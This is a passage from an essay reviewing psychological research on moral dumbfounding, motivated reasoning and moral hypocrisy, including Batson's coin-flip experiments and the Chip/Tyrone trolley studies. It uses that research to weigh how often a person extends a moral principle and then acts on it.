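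The researchers interviewed the other four and, where necessary, pointed out that their answers conflicted. One man said he had meant only that society disapproves of incest. The other three did hold a principle that conflicted with their verdict. One woman kept the principle that harmless acts are not wrong and withdrew her verdict on the siblings. Another kept her verdict and gave up the principle. The third, a man, admitted the conflict and changed nothing, like the man with the ten pounds. Royzman and colleagues counted only him as dumbfounded, or 1 of the 53 students (1.9 per cent).

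This is good evidence that the original interviews exaggerated dumbfounding, but it doesn't show that the students' reasons came before their verdicts. People may expect an act to do harm because they already feel it is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that a sincere belief in harm is a reason wherever it came from. That is a fair answer to the claim that people have no reasons. It doesn't support the extension argument much, because if people see harm mainly in what they already condemn, the girl won't see any in an arrangement she has always accepted.

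### The risk of harm

People can also condemn Julie and Mark while believing every word of the story. A drunk driver who gets home safely hasn't hurt anyone, but most people would blame him for taking the risk. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) suggests that people judge taboo acts the same way.

They first ran three surveys, with 238, 205 and 200 participants, about six stories in which someone breaks a taboo, including one in which Julie and Mark were now first cousins. The more likely people thought it was that an act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. However, in five of the six stories, the judgements correlated even more strongly with how disgusted people felt.

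Correlations can't show whether people condemn an act because of the risk, so the researchers ran an experiment with 636 participants. Some read about three ways the act could have done harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the couple visiting Switzerland instead of France. The reminder of possible harm raised the average wrongness rating, on a seven-point scale, from 4.6 to 5.0 for the story of Julie and Mark and from 6.1 to 6.5 for the story about eating human flesh.

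So people respond to risk when someone draws their attention to it. But the effects were small, and the participants who read about Switzerland and the like condemned the acts almost as strongly as the others did. The risk of harm may be one reason among several, or people may mostly use it to back up a judgement they would have made anyway.

Stanley and colleagues also point out that driving sober to the shops puts other people at some risk, yet hardly anyone thinks it is wrong. Anyone who condemns Julie and Mark for taking a risk therefore needs to say which risks are acceptable.

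### Whether people apply the reasons they endorse

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the beach will be packed, and Pat says "exactly!" Pat endorses this reason for staying away, but he had already decided not to go.

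The researchers therefore set a stricter test, attributing a person's judgement to a principle only if the person had also mentioned the principle, unprompted, when asked to explain the judgement. For the principle that it is wrong to risk harm, they later also required that people apply it to other cases. They were generous about what counted as a mention, accepting even "it's just wrong" as a statement of a moral norm.

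Participants read about Julie and Mark online, gave their verdict and saw a series of counterarguments. They then had to say how there could be anything wrong with an act that harmed nobody. They could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounded. The number of dumbfounded participants depended heavily on whom the researchers set aside for having a reason:

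| Dumbfounded participants among | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Those left after setting aside anyone who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Those left after setting aside only people who endorsed a reason and stated it unprompted | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
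| Those left when a harm-based reason also had to apply to other cases | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The two research groups disagree more about how to count dumbfounded people than about the data. Royzman and colleagues' rule classifies 9 of the 502 participants in the largest study as dumbfounded, or 1.8 per cent, almost exactly the rate they had found themselves. But it reaches that figure by excluding more than four-fifths of the participants, including many whose reasons may have been like Pat's.

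The rule also set aside people who didn't condemn Julie and Mark at all. In each study, more than half of those who said nothing was wrong (66 of 125 in the largest study) had endorsed a reason that supposedly explained why people condemn the act. Some of them may have been consistent, because a person can expect the siblings to regret it and still think adults may take that risk. But their answers show that researchers can't infer why someone made a judgement from the reasons they endorse.

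McHugh and colleagues tested whether people apply the harm principle elsewhere by asking how wrong it is for two people to do something that could harm either of them, whether boxing is wrong, and whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong. Only 1 of the 111 participants in Study 2 applied the principle in all three answers, and that person also endorsed it and stated it unprompted.

This test is too strict. Someone might think it is wrong to risk a close family relationship for an evening's fun, and this principle does not apply to boxing. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold such narrower principles about harm. Their result still counts against the idea that people condemn Julie and Mark by applying a general rule against risking harm, since anyone who endorses that rule for the siblings and ignores it for boxers is applying it selectively.

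The order of the questions also mattered. People who answered about boxing or contact sports first were more lenient towards risky activities in general than people who got the general question first. McHugh and colleagues think the sports reminded participants of risks they found acceptable. If so, the participants narrowed the principle to fit the sports they already accepted. The girl could do the same if she thought of the servant before settling on a principle.

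People who fail to state a principle may still have one. Most people can't state the grammatical rules they follow when they speak, and Stanley and colleagues note that many find it hard to put reasons about risk into words. The extension argument depends more on whether people apply a principle to new cases than on whether they can state it. McHugh and colleagues tested whether people apply a principle, but only for harm.

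### Dumbfounding in other countries and other stories

Nearly all this evidence came from Western participants and from one story about incest. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that the story puts people in such an abstract and unfamiliar position that they are "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded". People who can't explain their judgement of Julie and Mark might still have plenty of reasons for their everyday moral judgements.

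McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested people in China and India and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Most participants judged four stories and answered the same question about reasons after the counterarguments. Of the 42 Chinese participants who judged all four, 50 per cent gave the dumbfounded answer at least once, compared with 49 per cent of 181 Indian participants and 39 per cent of the 253 in the mixed group. Another 123 Chinese participants judged only the story about eating human flesh, and 38 per cent of them were dumbfounded.

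The rates for single stories were lower. Among the Indian participants (26 per cent) and the mixed group (19 per cent), the story that dumbfounded the most people was a version of the Push case from the trolley problem rather than a story about a taboo. Philosophers have offered many reasons for condemning the push, including the doctrine of double effect, but people can condemn it without knowing any of them.

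These figures probably include some people who did have a reason. The researchers didn't exclude people who endorsed a principle, and participants who claimed to have a valid reason had to type it in, which may have discouraged some from claiming one by the third or fourth story. Participants were also mostly students or graduates, so the rates may not hold for their countries as a whole. But the study makes it hard to dismiss dumbfounding as peculiar to American students or to one strange story.

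McHugh and colleagues attribute dumbfounding to how people learn to sort acts into right and wrong. Someone who has treated an act as wrong many times will do so automatically, even if they have never considered why. People get plenty of practice in condemning taboo acts, but they rarely discuss them, so they get hardly any practice in giving reasons.

This suggests that the girl will have reasons for her complaint about the cake, since children constantly argue about fair shares and have to defend their claims. The Heinz dilemma, in which people weigh a druggist's property against a woman's life, also invites argument, and it dumbfounded only 11 per cent of the Indian participants and 12 per cent of the mixed group. But none of these studies directly tested judgements about fair shares.

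Even when people have a reason for a moral judgement, it may apply to few other cases. In Royzman and colleagues' last study, 20 of the 53 students explained their verdicts with statements such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong". A person can apply that principle to every case of incest without reaching a conclusion about anything else. Likewise, the girl might have learned only that brothers must share cake equally with their sisters.

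Her acceptance of the servant's position could be a habit too. If everyone around her treats it as normal for an employer to decide when a servant may go out, she may never have needed a reason to accept it, and she may keep accepting it even after someone shows her that she has none. In the three studies of Julie and Mark by McHugh, McGann and their colleagues, only 7 to 14 per cent of participants switched between "wrong", "neutral" and "right" after reading the counterarguments.

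## Choosing the principle to fit the verdict

The people in the dumbfounding studies had run out of reasons. Someone who wants to keep a verdict can usually avoid this, because most people accept several principles that support different verdicts. Suppose a woman believes people must keep their promises and also that they should do whatever turns out best. When her brother tries to get out of helping her move house, she tells him that he promised. When she wants to get out of visiting him, she says everyone will have a better weekend if she stays home. She may never notice that she is choosing between the two principles.

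At step 5 of the extension argument, an agent that chooses principles the way this woman does will extend them when it likes the conclusion and narrow them when it doesn't.

### How wishes affect reasoning

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that wishes mainly affect which reasons people look for. People still can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that looks good enough to persuade an impartial observer. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't realise that her search was one-sided, or that with different hopes she might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

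People need a case that looks reasonable, so they can't always reach the conclusion they want. Kunda notes that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. This leaves some hope for step 5, because a girl who would prefer to leave the servant's position alone still needs a reason, and sometimes she won't find one.

She would probably do better if her only aim were to be right. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and were less influenced by ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. However, they relied on first impressions as much as ever if they learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. In one experiment, expecting to justify their judgements made people judge worse, because they let uninformative details about a person weaken their predictions.

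Psychologists objected in the 1970s that much of what looks like wishful thinking can be explained without wishes. For example, a student who has always had good marks has reason to expect more of them. Researchers can partly meet this objection by changing a detail that people themselves consider irrelevant, because people then have no good reason to answer differently.

### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

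Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues studied this in *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), using two principles that philosophers have long set against each other. Consequentialism holds that an act is right or wrong depending on how good its consequences are. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they have the best consequences.

The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm him for a greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not count, and 87 per cent said the same of nationality, but 62 per cent thought age should count. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ on any of this.

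In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of the Push case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half of them, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was White. The students rated the act and some general statements, such as that we should never kill innocent people even if the net result is better. Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when the victim was Chip. Students who were more conservative answered much the same for both men.

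In the second experiment, 176 students and members of the public read about throwing a man off an overcrowded lifeboat when he was too badly injured to survive anyway. This time only his name differed, and liberals were again more willing to sacrifice Chip. When asked, 92 per cent of the members of the public said they would not have answered differently if the man had been of another race.

"Chip Ellsworth III" also suggests inherited money, so some liberals may have been reacting to his class. That would still be a bias unless they thought a rich man's life counts for less. A bigger problem is that the researchers combined the ratings of the act and of the general statements into one score, so the results don't show how much people changed their principles and how much they changed only their verdict on the act.

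Conservatives showed the bias in an experiment about the Iraq War, conducted early in the conflict. The 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing it would probably kill innocent civilians. Conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when Americans attacked and Iraqi civilians died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and American civilians died. Liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two versions differed in who was fighting and for what, as well as in who died. A conservative who thought the Americans had the better cause could judge the two attacks differently without caring about the victims' nationality.

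In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences before reading the same scenarios. The sentences contained words such as "flag" and "loyal" for some students, and "diversity" and "equal" for others. When the victims were Iraqi, students who had seen the patriotic words gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 7 in favour of the attack, compared with 3.59 for the others. The words made no reliable difference when the victims were American. Because words can be assigned at random, unlike people's politics, this experiment would be good evidence that the preference came before the principle, but the comparison rests on 43 people. In four of the five experiments, the key result also had a p-value between .03 and .05. Real effects tested in large enough samples would normally produce some much smaller p-values.

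Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, take a kinder view of inconsistency. They think people want to do the right thing, but that the situation affects which of their moral beliefs they apply. A doctor whose dying patient asks for drugs to end his life may feel bound both by her oath and by his wishes, and a small change in the circumstances can determine which she follows. This may well be true of the woman who appeals to promises one week and consequences the next. It is a weaker defence of the liberals in the trolley experiment, because they were swayed by a detail that nearly everybody thought should make no difference.

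### Giving the same answer twice

In Study 2, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley scenarios, one after the other, and told them not to turn back. If liberals had thought a Black man's life should count for more, they could have shown it by answering the two differently. But the students were almost perfectly consistent. Their two scores correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 got the same score both times. All of them wrote that race should not be a factor.

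Among liberals, though, the answer they gave in both cases seemed to depend on which man they read about first. The scores below are in standard deviations from the sample's average, and higher scores mean more consequentialist answers. They exclude students who called themselves moderate.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who read about Tyrone first | −0.45 | −0.51 |
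| Liberals who read about Chip first | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conservatives who read about Tyrone first | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Conservatives who read about Chip first | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Liberals who began with Tyrone were reluctant to sacrifice him and then just as reluctant to sacrifice Chip, while those who began with Chip were more willing to sacrifice both. Both groups kept their second verdict consistent with their first, so whatever bias went into the first carried over to the second. As with the philosophers and the trolley problem, nobody could have detected the bias from one person's answers. Conservatives showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

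The evidence for this effect of order among liberals is weaker than it looks. The researchers report F(1, 68) = 4.82, p = .032, for how the effect of order depended on politics. The 68 is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model, but there were only 38 students. Two answers each make 76, and subtracting the model's eight terms leaves 68, so the analysis appears to have treated each student's two answers as if they came from different people. The two answers had a correlation of .98, so the second adds almost no information. Counting each student once would leave 34 degrees of freedom and cut F to about 2.4, which gives a p-value of about .13.

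Study 2 alone therefore doesn't establish that a biased first verdict spreads. It is much better evidence that people repeat their first answer, because that finding doesn't depend on the faulty test.

The students may have had more than one reason for repeating their first answer. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* suggests that one decision can affect the next either because people want to be consistent with their earlier decisions, partly so as not to seem biased or careless, or because the first case makes some consideration more salient. A student who refused to sacrifice Tyrone and a minute later agreed to sacrifice Chip would have looked as if race mattered to him. If people are consistent mainly to avoid looking bad, an agent that doesn't care how it looks could lack much of the human motive for consistency.

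A first verdict can influence the next even when people think the two cases differ. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, 1,168 people rated their moral outrage at the film producer Harvey Weinstein and at the comedian Louis CK, whose case was less severe. Of those who rated Weinstein first, 25.6 per cent gave both men the same rating, compared with 12.2 per cent of those who rated Louis CK first. Average outrage at Louis CK was 5.94 when he came first and 6.53 when he came after Weinstein, while outrage at Weinstein hardly changed. People who have just condemned something serious may not want to seem to excuse something milder. This reluctance could help the extension argument a little, since the girl starts from a complaint, but many people would consider a badly divided cake the milder case.

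### Ways out of an unwelcome conclusion

The students in Study 2 had no way to justify different verdicts, because the two scenarios were nearly the same and they had all rejected the obvious difference between them. People usually have more differences to choose from. Effron and Helgason (2023), in *Moral inconsistency*, review their own research on why people judge others' behaviour inconsistently, and name three factors: motivation, imagination and repetition. They treat the excuses people make for their own conduct as a separate subject.

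The simplest way for a motivated person to keep two conflicting verdicts is to find a distinction between the cases. PsyPost's *College students favor free speech restrictions that protect marginalized groups* describes an experiment in which students were more likely to support a ban on offensive public statements about Jews or Muslims than about white people. A student who wants the ban only in the first case can say that minorities need more protection. That could be an excuse, but the students supported the ban about equally for Jewish, Muslim, Black and transgender people, as they would if they sincerely held the principle.

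People can also keep the principle and change their view of the facts. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe how people adjust facts to fit a moral conclusion, and recall the psychologist Melvin Lerner's interest in why people blame victims for their misfortunes. The girl might decide that the servant must have done something to lose her employer's trust. She would then see no conflict with her principle, because she would accept the same restriction if she had behaved badly herself.

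Unlike a factual claim, a claim about what might have happened can't be proved false. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) identifies three choices people make when they imagine alternatives to reality.

Partisans choose what to imagine. Republicans tended to say, when asked, that the COVID-19 situation would have been much better if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, while Democrats tended to say it would have been much worse, so each side could blame the other's candidate.

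People also choose whether to focus on how close or how far an imagined alternative is from reality. They judge a lie less harshly after imagining how it could have been true, especially if the lie suits their politics. For example, the Trump administration falsely claimed that Trump's 2017 inauguration had drawn the largest crowd in inaugural history, then suggested that more people would have come in better weather. Someone who condemned the lie could imagine the same good weather and point out that it hadn't happened.

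Finally, people choose how much weight to give to what could have happened. Some supporters of Trump and of Joe Biden agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened while Biden was president, but the Trump supporters still blamed Biden more for it.

Effron and colleagues suggest that only imagination may limit people's ability to condemn and excuse whom they like. This seems too strong, since they also say that imagination has limits. The alternatives people imagine usually obey the laws of nature and are easy to picture, for example because they undo a recent event. Kunda's limit also applies, because the imagined alternative has to look like a respectable reason.

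The girl's principle still leaves her a good deal of room. It forbids imposing terms that one would refuse for oneself, so she has to imagine the employer in the servant's place and decide what he would accept. Nobody can check her answer, so if she wants to leave the arrangement alone, she can picture him as a contented servant who is glad not to have to make decisions. Any rule of fairness that asks people to imagine changing places leaves similar room. It may lead them to care about someone they had ignored, but it also makes it easy to imagine that this person doesn't mind.

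Repetition, the third factor in Effron and Helgason's review, can influence moral judgment even when people don't want to reach a particular conclusion. If people grow more tolerant of behaviour the more often they see it, the girl could accept the servant's position out of habit, even if she has nothing to gain from it.

People can also keep a principle but hold it less firmly. In two preregistered studies, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2021, *Making moral principles suit yourself*) asked some participants to recall times they had broken a moral principle and others to recall times someone else had. Those who recalled their own violations then agreed less strongly with the principles than the others did, partly because they were more willing to excuse themselves. This comparison alone can't show whether recalling their own violations made people more lenient or recalling other people's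 made them stricter.

Stanley and colleagues distinguish believing less in a principle from making an exception to it. Someone who decides that a principle doesn't cover her own case can still believe in it as strongly as before, while someone who believes in it less may apply it less strictly everywhere, even where she has nothing at stake. If the girl once told the employer that the servant had slipped out, remembering it might make her object less to anyone controlling another person.

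Some people narrow a principle because following it fully would require great sacrifices. Effron and Helgason mention a couple who adopted 22 children because they wanted to be consistent in helping children who needed a home. Nobody would accuse a couple who stopped at three of motivated reasoning. Effron and Helgason also argue that moral progress may need inconsistency, since people who had considered same-sex marriage and racial desegregation wrong had to start accepting them. But people who change their minds for a reason they can state are not inconsistent in the sense used here.

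### Freedom of speech and the first verdict

Six studies that Nikolai Haahjem Eftedal and Lotte Thomsen published in 2021 suggest that people can't simply reach whatever verdict they like, even with so many ways out. According to Aarhus University's summary, *New Publication from Lotte Thomsen in Cognition*, people across the political spectrum are more willing to restrict speech they disagree with, but they believe they are unbiased, and they try to correct the bias once they risk revealing it.

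In two of the studies, participants judged two versions of the same scenario that differed only in the political direction of the speech. They judged the first version in line with their politics and then judged the second the same way. In another study, people were less harsh in condemning restrictions on speech they supported if they had already judged restrictions on speech they opposed. Participants also broadly agreed in the abstract that both sides of a contested issue should have equal speech rights. These separate experiments on another subject therefore support the pattern that Uhlmann and colleagues reported in 38 students.

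Suppose a conservative hears that a university has banned a left-wing speaker, and he approves. When he then hears that it has banned a right-wing speaker, he feels he has to accept that as well. If he had heard the news in the other order, he would have defended the right-wing speaker and then, reluctantly, the left-wing one. He ends up consistent either way. His principle and his wish to be consistent were the same both times, so the order of the news determined whether he defended an opponent's freedom of speech or accepted a ban on an ally.

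Participants felt much less need to be consistent when the speech was of a kind widely seen as too extreme. Some may have accepted looking inconsistent because they thought the alternative was worse. Others may have thought that extremism was a relevant difference.

### Whether the girl extends her principle

Step 5 is most likely to succeed if an agent first commits to a principle in a case where it likes the result, and soon afterwards meets a case that differs only in ways it has already called irrelevant. The conservative who starts with the right-wing speaker is in this position. The girl also liked the result when she applied her principle to the cake, but years have passed, and the servant's case differs in many ways. The servant is an adult, she gets wages, and she agreed to take the job. The girl could use any of these differences to narrow her principle, and many impartial observers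 would accept the last one.

It isn't clear which verdict came first. The girl may have seen servants ask for permission to go out long before she argued with her brother about cake. If so, she could have learned that whoever runs a household sets its rules, and consistency would count against her complaint about the cake.

These experiments give no success rate for step 5, because the researchers mostly measured whether people treated two cases alike and how order affected them. They did not count how often people extended a principle they could have narrowed. The earlier illustration assumed a rate of four in five, which looks too high for an agent that benefits from the existing arrangement. If the agent extends its principle only half the time, and the other steps succeed as often as before, the whole argument succeeds about one time in eight instead of one in five.

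The girl's wishes could also favour the servant. If she is fond of the servant, she may look for a principle that condemns the employer's control and find the one she learned from the cake. Step 5 would then succeed easily, but the girl would be using the principle to justify a conclusion she already wanted.

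## Moral hypocrisy and what it costs the hypocrite

Suppose the girl does decide that the employer has no right to keep the servant indoors. At step 6 of the extension argument, she has to act on this conclusion, and she will lose the employer's friendship if she helps the servant leave. She could instead tell her friends how strongly she disapproves and keep visiting the house.

That would be moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Psychologists also use the term for holding other people to a stricter rule than oneself. They have mostly studied both kinds by giving people a chance to be unfair in some small way, when they would lose very little by being fair, and less than the girl would.

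### Batson's coin

The best-known experiments are by the American psychologist Daniel Batson. Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, asked female undergraduates to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. As Sie (2015) describes the set-up in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, one task was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was tedious and earned nothing. The students decided alone behind a closed door. They knew they would never meet the other participant, who would not find out that anyone had assigned the tasks.

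When the researchers said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task. Only one said afterwards that this was moral. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

The researchers then told another 20 students that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left them a coin. Ten flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more of ten people only about 1% of the time, so very likely some of the nine, at a best guess about four, lost the flip and took the better task anyway.

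Ninety per cent of the students who didn't flip also took the better task, so flipping the coin didn't help the other participant. But it improved the students' opinion of themselves, as those who got the better task after flipping rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

Raising the stakes made people less fair. In a version where doing a task badly could lead to electric shocks, only 30 per cent used the coin and all the participants took the better task.

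### The labelled coin and the mirror

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, compared two ways people might cheat like this and still feel moral. They might misperceive what they did. For example, a student who doesn't decide before the flip whether heads means she wins can look at either result and conclude that she won. Or they might know what they did but avoid comparing it with their standard of fairness.

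To rule out misperception, the researchers labelled the two sides of the coin to show who would get the better task. Students who flipped it still didn't divide the tasks fairly. In another study, students chose in front of a mirror. The researchers expected this to make them more self-aware and so more likely to compare their conduct with their standard. Those who flipped the coin divided the tasks fairly. Even among students who didn't use the coin, the share who took the better task fell to 62 per cent.

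This looks encouraging for step 6, since it suggests that people follow a principle once they have to look at themselves. But when nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, four students facing the mirror said that the most moral thing was to take the better task themselves, and five said that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. They had adjusted their standard to fit their conduct, which is a kind of narrowing. If the mirror creates pressure for consistency, people relieve it by changing either their conduct or their standard, whichever is easier. A principle they have just read on an instruction sheet is harder to change than one they haven't yet put into words.

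However, the evidence about the mirror is thin. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, points out that only ten of the students facing the mirror had flipped the coin. For his master's thesis, he repeated the experiment using Batson's materials and 161 students, who faced no mirror, faced one or sat surrounded by 13. Among those who flipped the coin, 68 per cent took the better task with no mirror, 73 per cent with one and 70 per cent with 13.

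Without the mirror result, there is little evidence that people avoid comparing their conduct with their standard. The labelled coin shows that they can cheat without misperceiving the flip, but they may just as well make the comparison, see that they fall short, and take the better task anyway. Many of Defever's students seem to have done this. When he asked them for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 72 per cent said flipping the coin or giving the other person the better task, yet about 75 per cent kept the better task. Of the 63 who took it without flipping, only two said this was the most moral choice.

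Defever's results also cast some doubt on how good the cheats felt about themselves. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, had tested whether students who won the flip honestly explained the flippers' high self-ratings, and found no support for this. By Sie's account, students who flipped and cheated rated their choice at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who took the task without flipping. In Defever's larger sample the figures were 5.06 and 4.32, a difference he reports as not significant, while the honest winners rated themselves at 7.71. So the flippers' high ratings may have come mostly from the students who won honestly.

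The basic finding did hold up. Of the 81 students who flipped the coin in Defever's experiment, about 70 per cent took the better task, which is too many for a fair coin but well below Batson's nine in ten. Sixteen of the 81 lost the flip and took the better task anyway. Another 41 won and kept it, so at most 40 lost, and the sixteen were at least two-fifths of them. The other losers accepted the result.

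### Whether people plan to ignore the coin

Batson's results seemed to show that people flip the coin only to look fair, intending to ignore it if they lose. Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, think people flip in the hope of winning, because a win would give them both the better task and a clear conscience. They start looking for an excuse only if they lose. A good one is that nobody made them flip, and they could have just taken the task.

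One way to tell the two explanations apart is to offer people a binding coin flip. Someone who plans to cheat should take the better task outright, while someone who hopes to win fairly might still risk the flip. In one of Lin and Miller's studies, participants could let a randomiser decide who got a task with a possible $10 bonus, knowing that its decision would be final. INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good* reports that 495 of 804 people, or 62 per cent, chose to use it. The researchers had reminded them that people consider a coin toss the fairest method, which may have raised the figure, but most still gave up a guaranteed advantage for an even chance.

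This doesn't prove that the people who cheat on an optional flip also meant well. A better test would randomly offer participants either a binding flip or an optional one. If many people plan to cheat, more should flip when it is optional. In Lin and Miller's last study, 54 per cent used an optional randomiser, which is lower than the 62 per cent for the binding flip, though comparing separate studies is only a rough guide.

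The last study also let people see the randomiser's result and then undo their decision to use it. Some of those who lost "un-clicked" it and assigned themselves the better task. Winners were much less likely to un-click. Anyone who had used the randomiser just to look fair would presumably want to keep looking fair, so un-clicking looks more like a change of mind.

If Lin and Miller are right, many people follow a principle of fairness until they find out what they will lose by it. The girl would then do well to commit early, for instance by promising to help the servant before she learns how angry the employer will be.

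Sie doubts that Batson's participants accepted the principle of equal chances. Suppose you kneel to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and notice an expensive bracelet within reach. It would be kind to toss a coin for it with the next person who comes to help, but few people would think they had to. A student who gets to divide the tasks has had similar luck. When the researchers bring up fairness, she may endorse a rule she neither follows nor ought to follow in everyday life, and her rating of 4.4 may mean only that she could have done better.

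This account is plausible for the students who simply took the better task, but less so for those who flipped a coin, lost and took it anyway, because they had chosen the fair procedure themselves. The girl could still use the same reasoning. If she decided that helping the servant would be admirable but not obligatory, she could stay at home without contradicting herself.

The earlier illustration assumed that step 6 succeeds four times in five. In Lin and Miller's last study, most of the people who lost then assigned the tasks as if following the randomiser, but only about half of those gave the other person the better task. If step 6 succeeds half the time, the whole argument succeeds about one time in twelve instead of one in eight. Even that estimate may be too high, because the worst these people faced was a task without a bonus.

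### Judging oneself more gently than a stranger

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno used a similar choice of tasks to study double standards in judgement. Participants could assign an easy task and a tedious one themselves or let a random procedure do it. Northeastern University (2007) reports that about 88 per cent gave themselves the easy task without using the random procedure. They judged themselves much less harshly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. People were equally lenient towards a stranger who supposedly shared a trivial trait with them.

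Different people judged the two acts, so no participant could have found the double standard by checking her own views. The same was true of the philosophers and the trolley problem.

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans and did not reproduce the original findings, which came from only 76 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. In the new experiment, the researchers divided people into trivial groups, based on whether they had over- or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. People generally thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as they had themselves. But when the researchers tested 606 Democrats and Republicans, people judged their political opponents' choices to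 be less fair than those of their own side.

Valdesolo and DeSteno next tested where the leniency comes from. They had some participants keep a string of digits in mind while judging, which leaves less capacity for reasoning. These participants judged their own unfairness as severely as a stranger's (Northeastern University, 2008). The researchers concluded that people first react negatively to unfairness, even their own, and then reason their way to an excuse for themselves. If so, people automatically feel pressure to apply their principles to themselves, and reasoning weakens it.

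Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, found the same effect of mental load among 150 Chinese students, who rated how acceptable various misdeeds were when they or someone else committed them. The control group rated their own misdeeds about 0.50 points more acceptable than someone else's. This gap fell to 0.03 points among students who had to remember a string of letters and numbers, but rose to 1.01 points among students who had just done the tiring task of naming the colour of printed words while ignoring their meaning.

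If excuses take mental effort, we might expect tired people to make fewer of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that tiredness also weakens the self-control that limits hypocrisy. This may be right, but it lets the theory explain either more hypocrisy or less in tired people. The effects are also suspiciously large. The control and memory groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, although the students said the memory task interfered only a little more with their reading than the control task did (2.9 against 2.1 on a seven-point scale). The students were also judging imagined misdeeds rather than anything they had done.

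Schwitzgebel took Valdesolo and DeSteno's second study as support for his doubts about moral reflection. In a blog post, *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), he suggests that reflection sometimes improves people's behaviour and sometimes only entrenches their rationalisations. He had once thought that it improved people overall, but thinking about how ethics professors behave was making him less sure. Ethicists spend their working lives on the first five steps of the extension argument. If they behave no better than other people, reaching a principled conclusion won't make step 6 much more likely.

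### A study of double standards in the brain

Valley Liu, Xiaochu Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of double standards in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps people weigh rewards, risks and social rules. *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* (Dolan, 2026) describes their study, published in *Cell Reports*. Fifty-eight people had their brains scanned while they played a game in which they told a learner the number on a card and could earn more by lying. They then watched someone else play and rated each choice from extremely immoral to extremely moral.

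Profit strongly influenced people's own choices, while their ratings of the other player depended on whether that player had been honest. In people who were more consistent, activity in the region followed a similar pattern during both tasks. In less consistent people, the patterns did not match, and the region had weaker connections to areas that process rewards and moral rules while they made their own choices. The researchers think that these people know the principle but fail to apply it when they choose.

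The scans alone can't establish this, because caring more about money might make people both lie more and show different brain responses to the two tasks. The researchers therefore applied electrical stimulation to the region in half of another 52 people and gave the rest a sham version. Real stimulation widened the gap between what people did and how they judged. This is better evidence that the region matters for consistency, though the gap would also widen if stimulation made money more tempting. Dolan notes that some people may be inconsistent on purpose, preaching high standards to protect their reputation while they profit from breaking them.

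Even on the researchers' own interpretation, knowing a principle doesn't automatically make people act on it. The brain has to do some extra work each time there is something to gain.

### What people condemn in hypocrites

People dislike hypocrites, and *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) lists some of the consequences. A scandal damages a politician more if it involves hypocrisy. In a laboratory study, participants were less likely to choose job applicants who had done something slightly wrong, and more likely to offer them a lower wage, if the misdeed also seemed hypocritical. Share prices can fall when companies look hypocritical.

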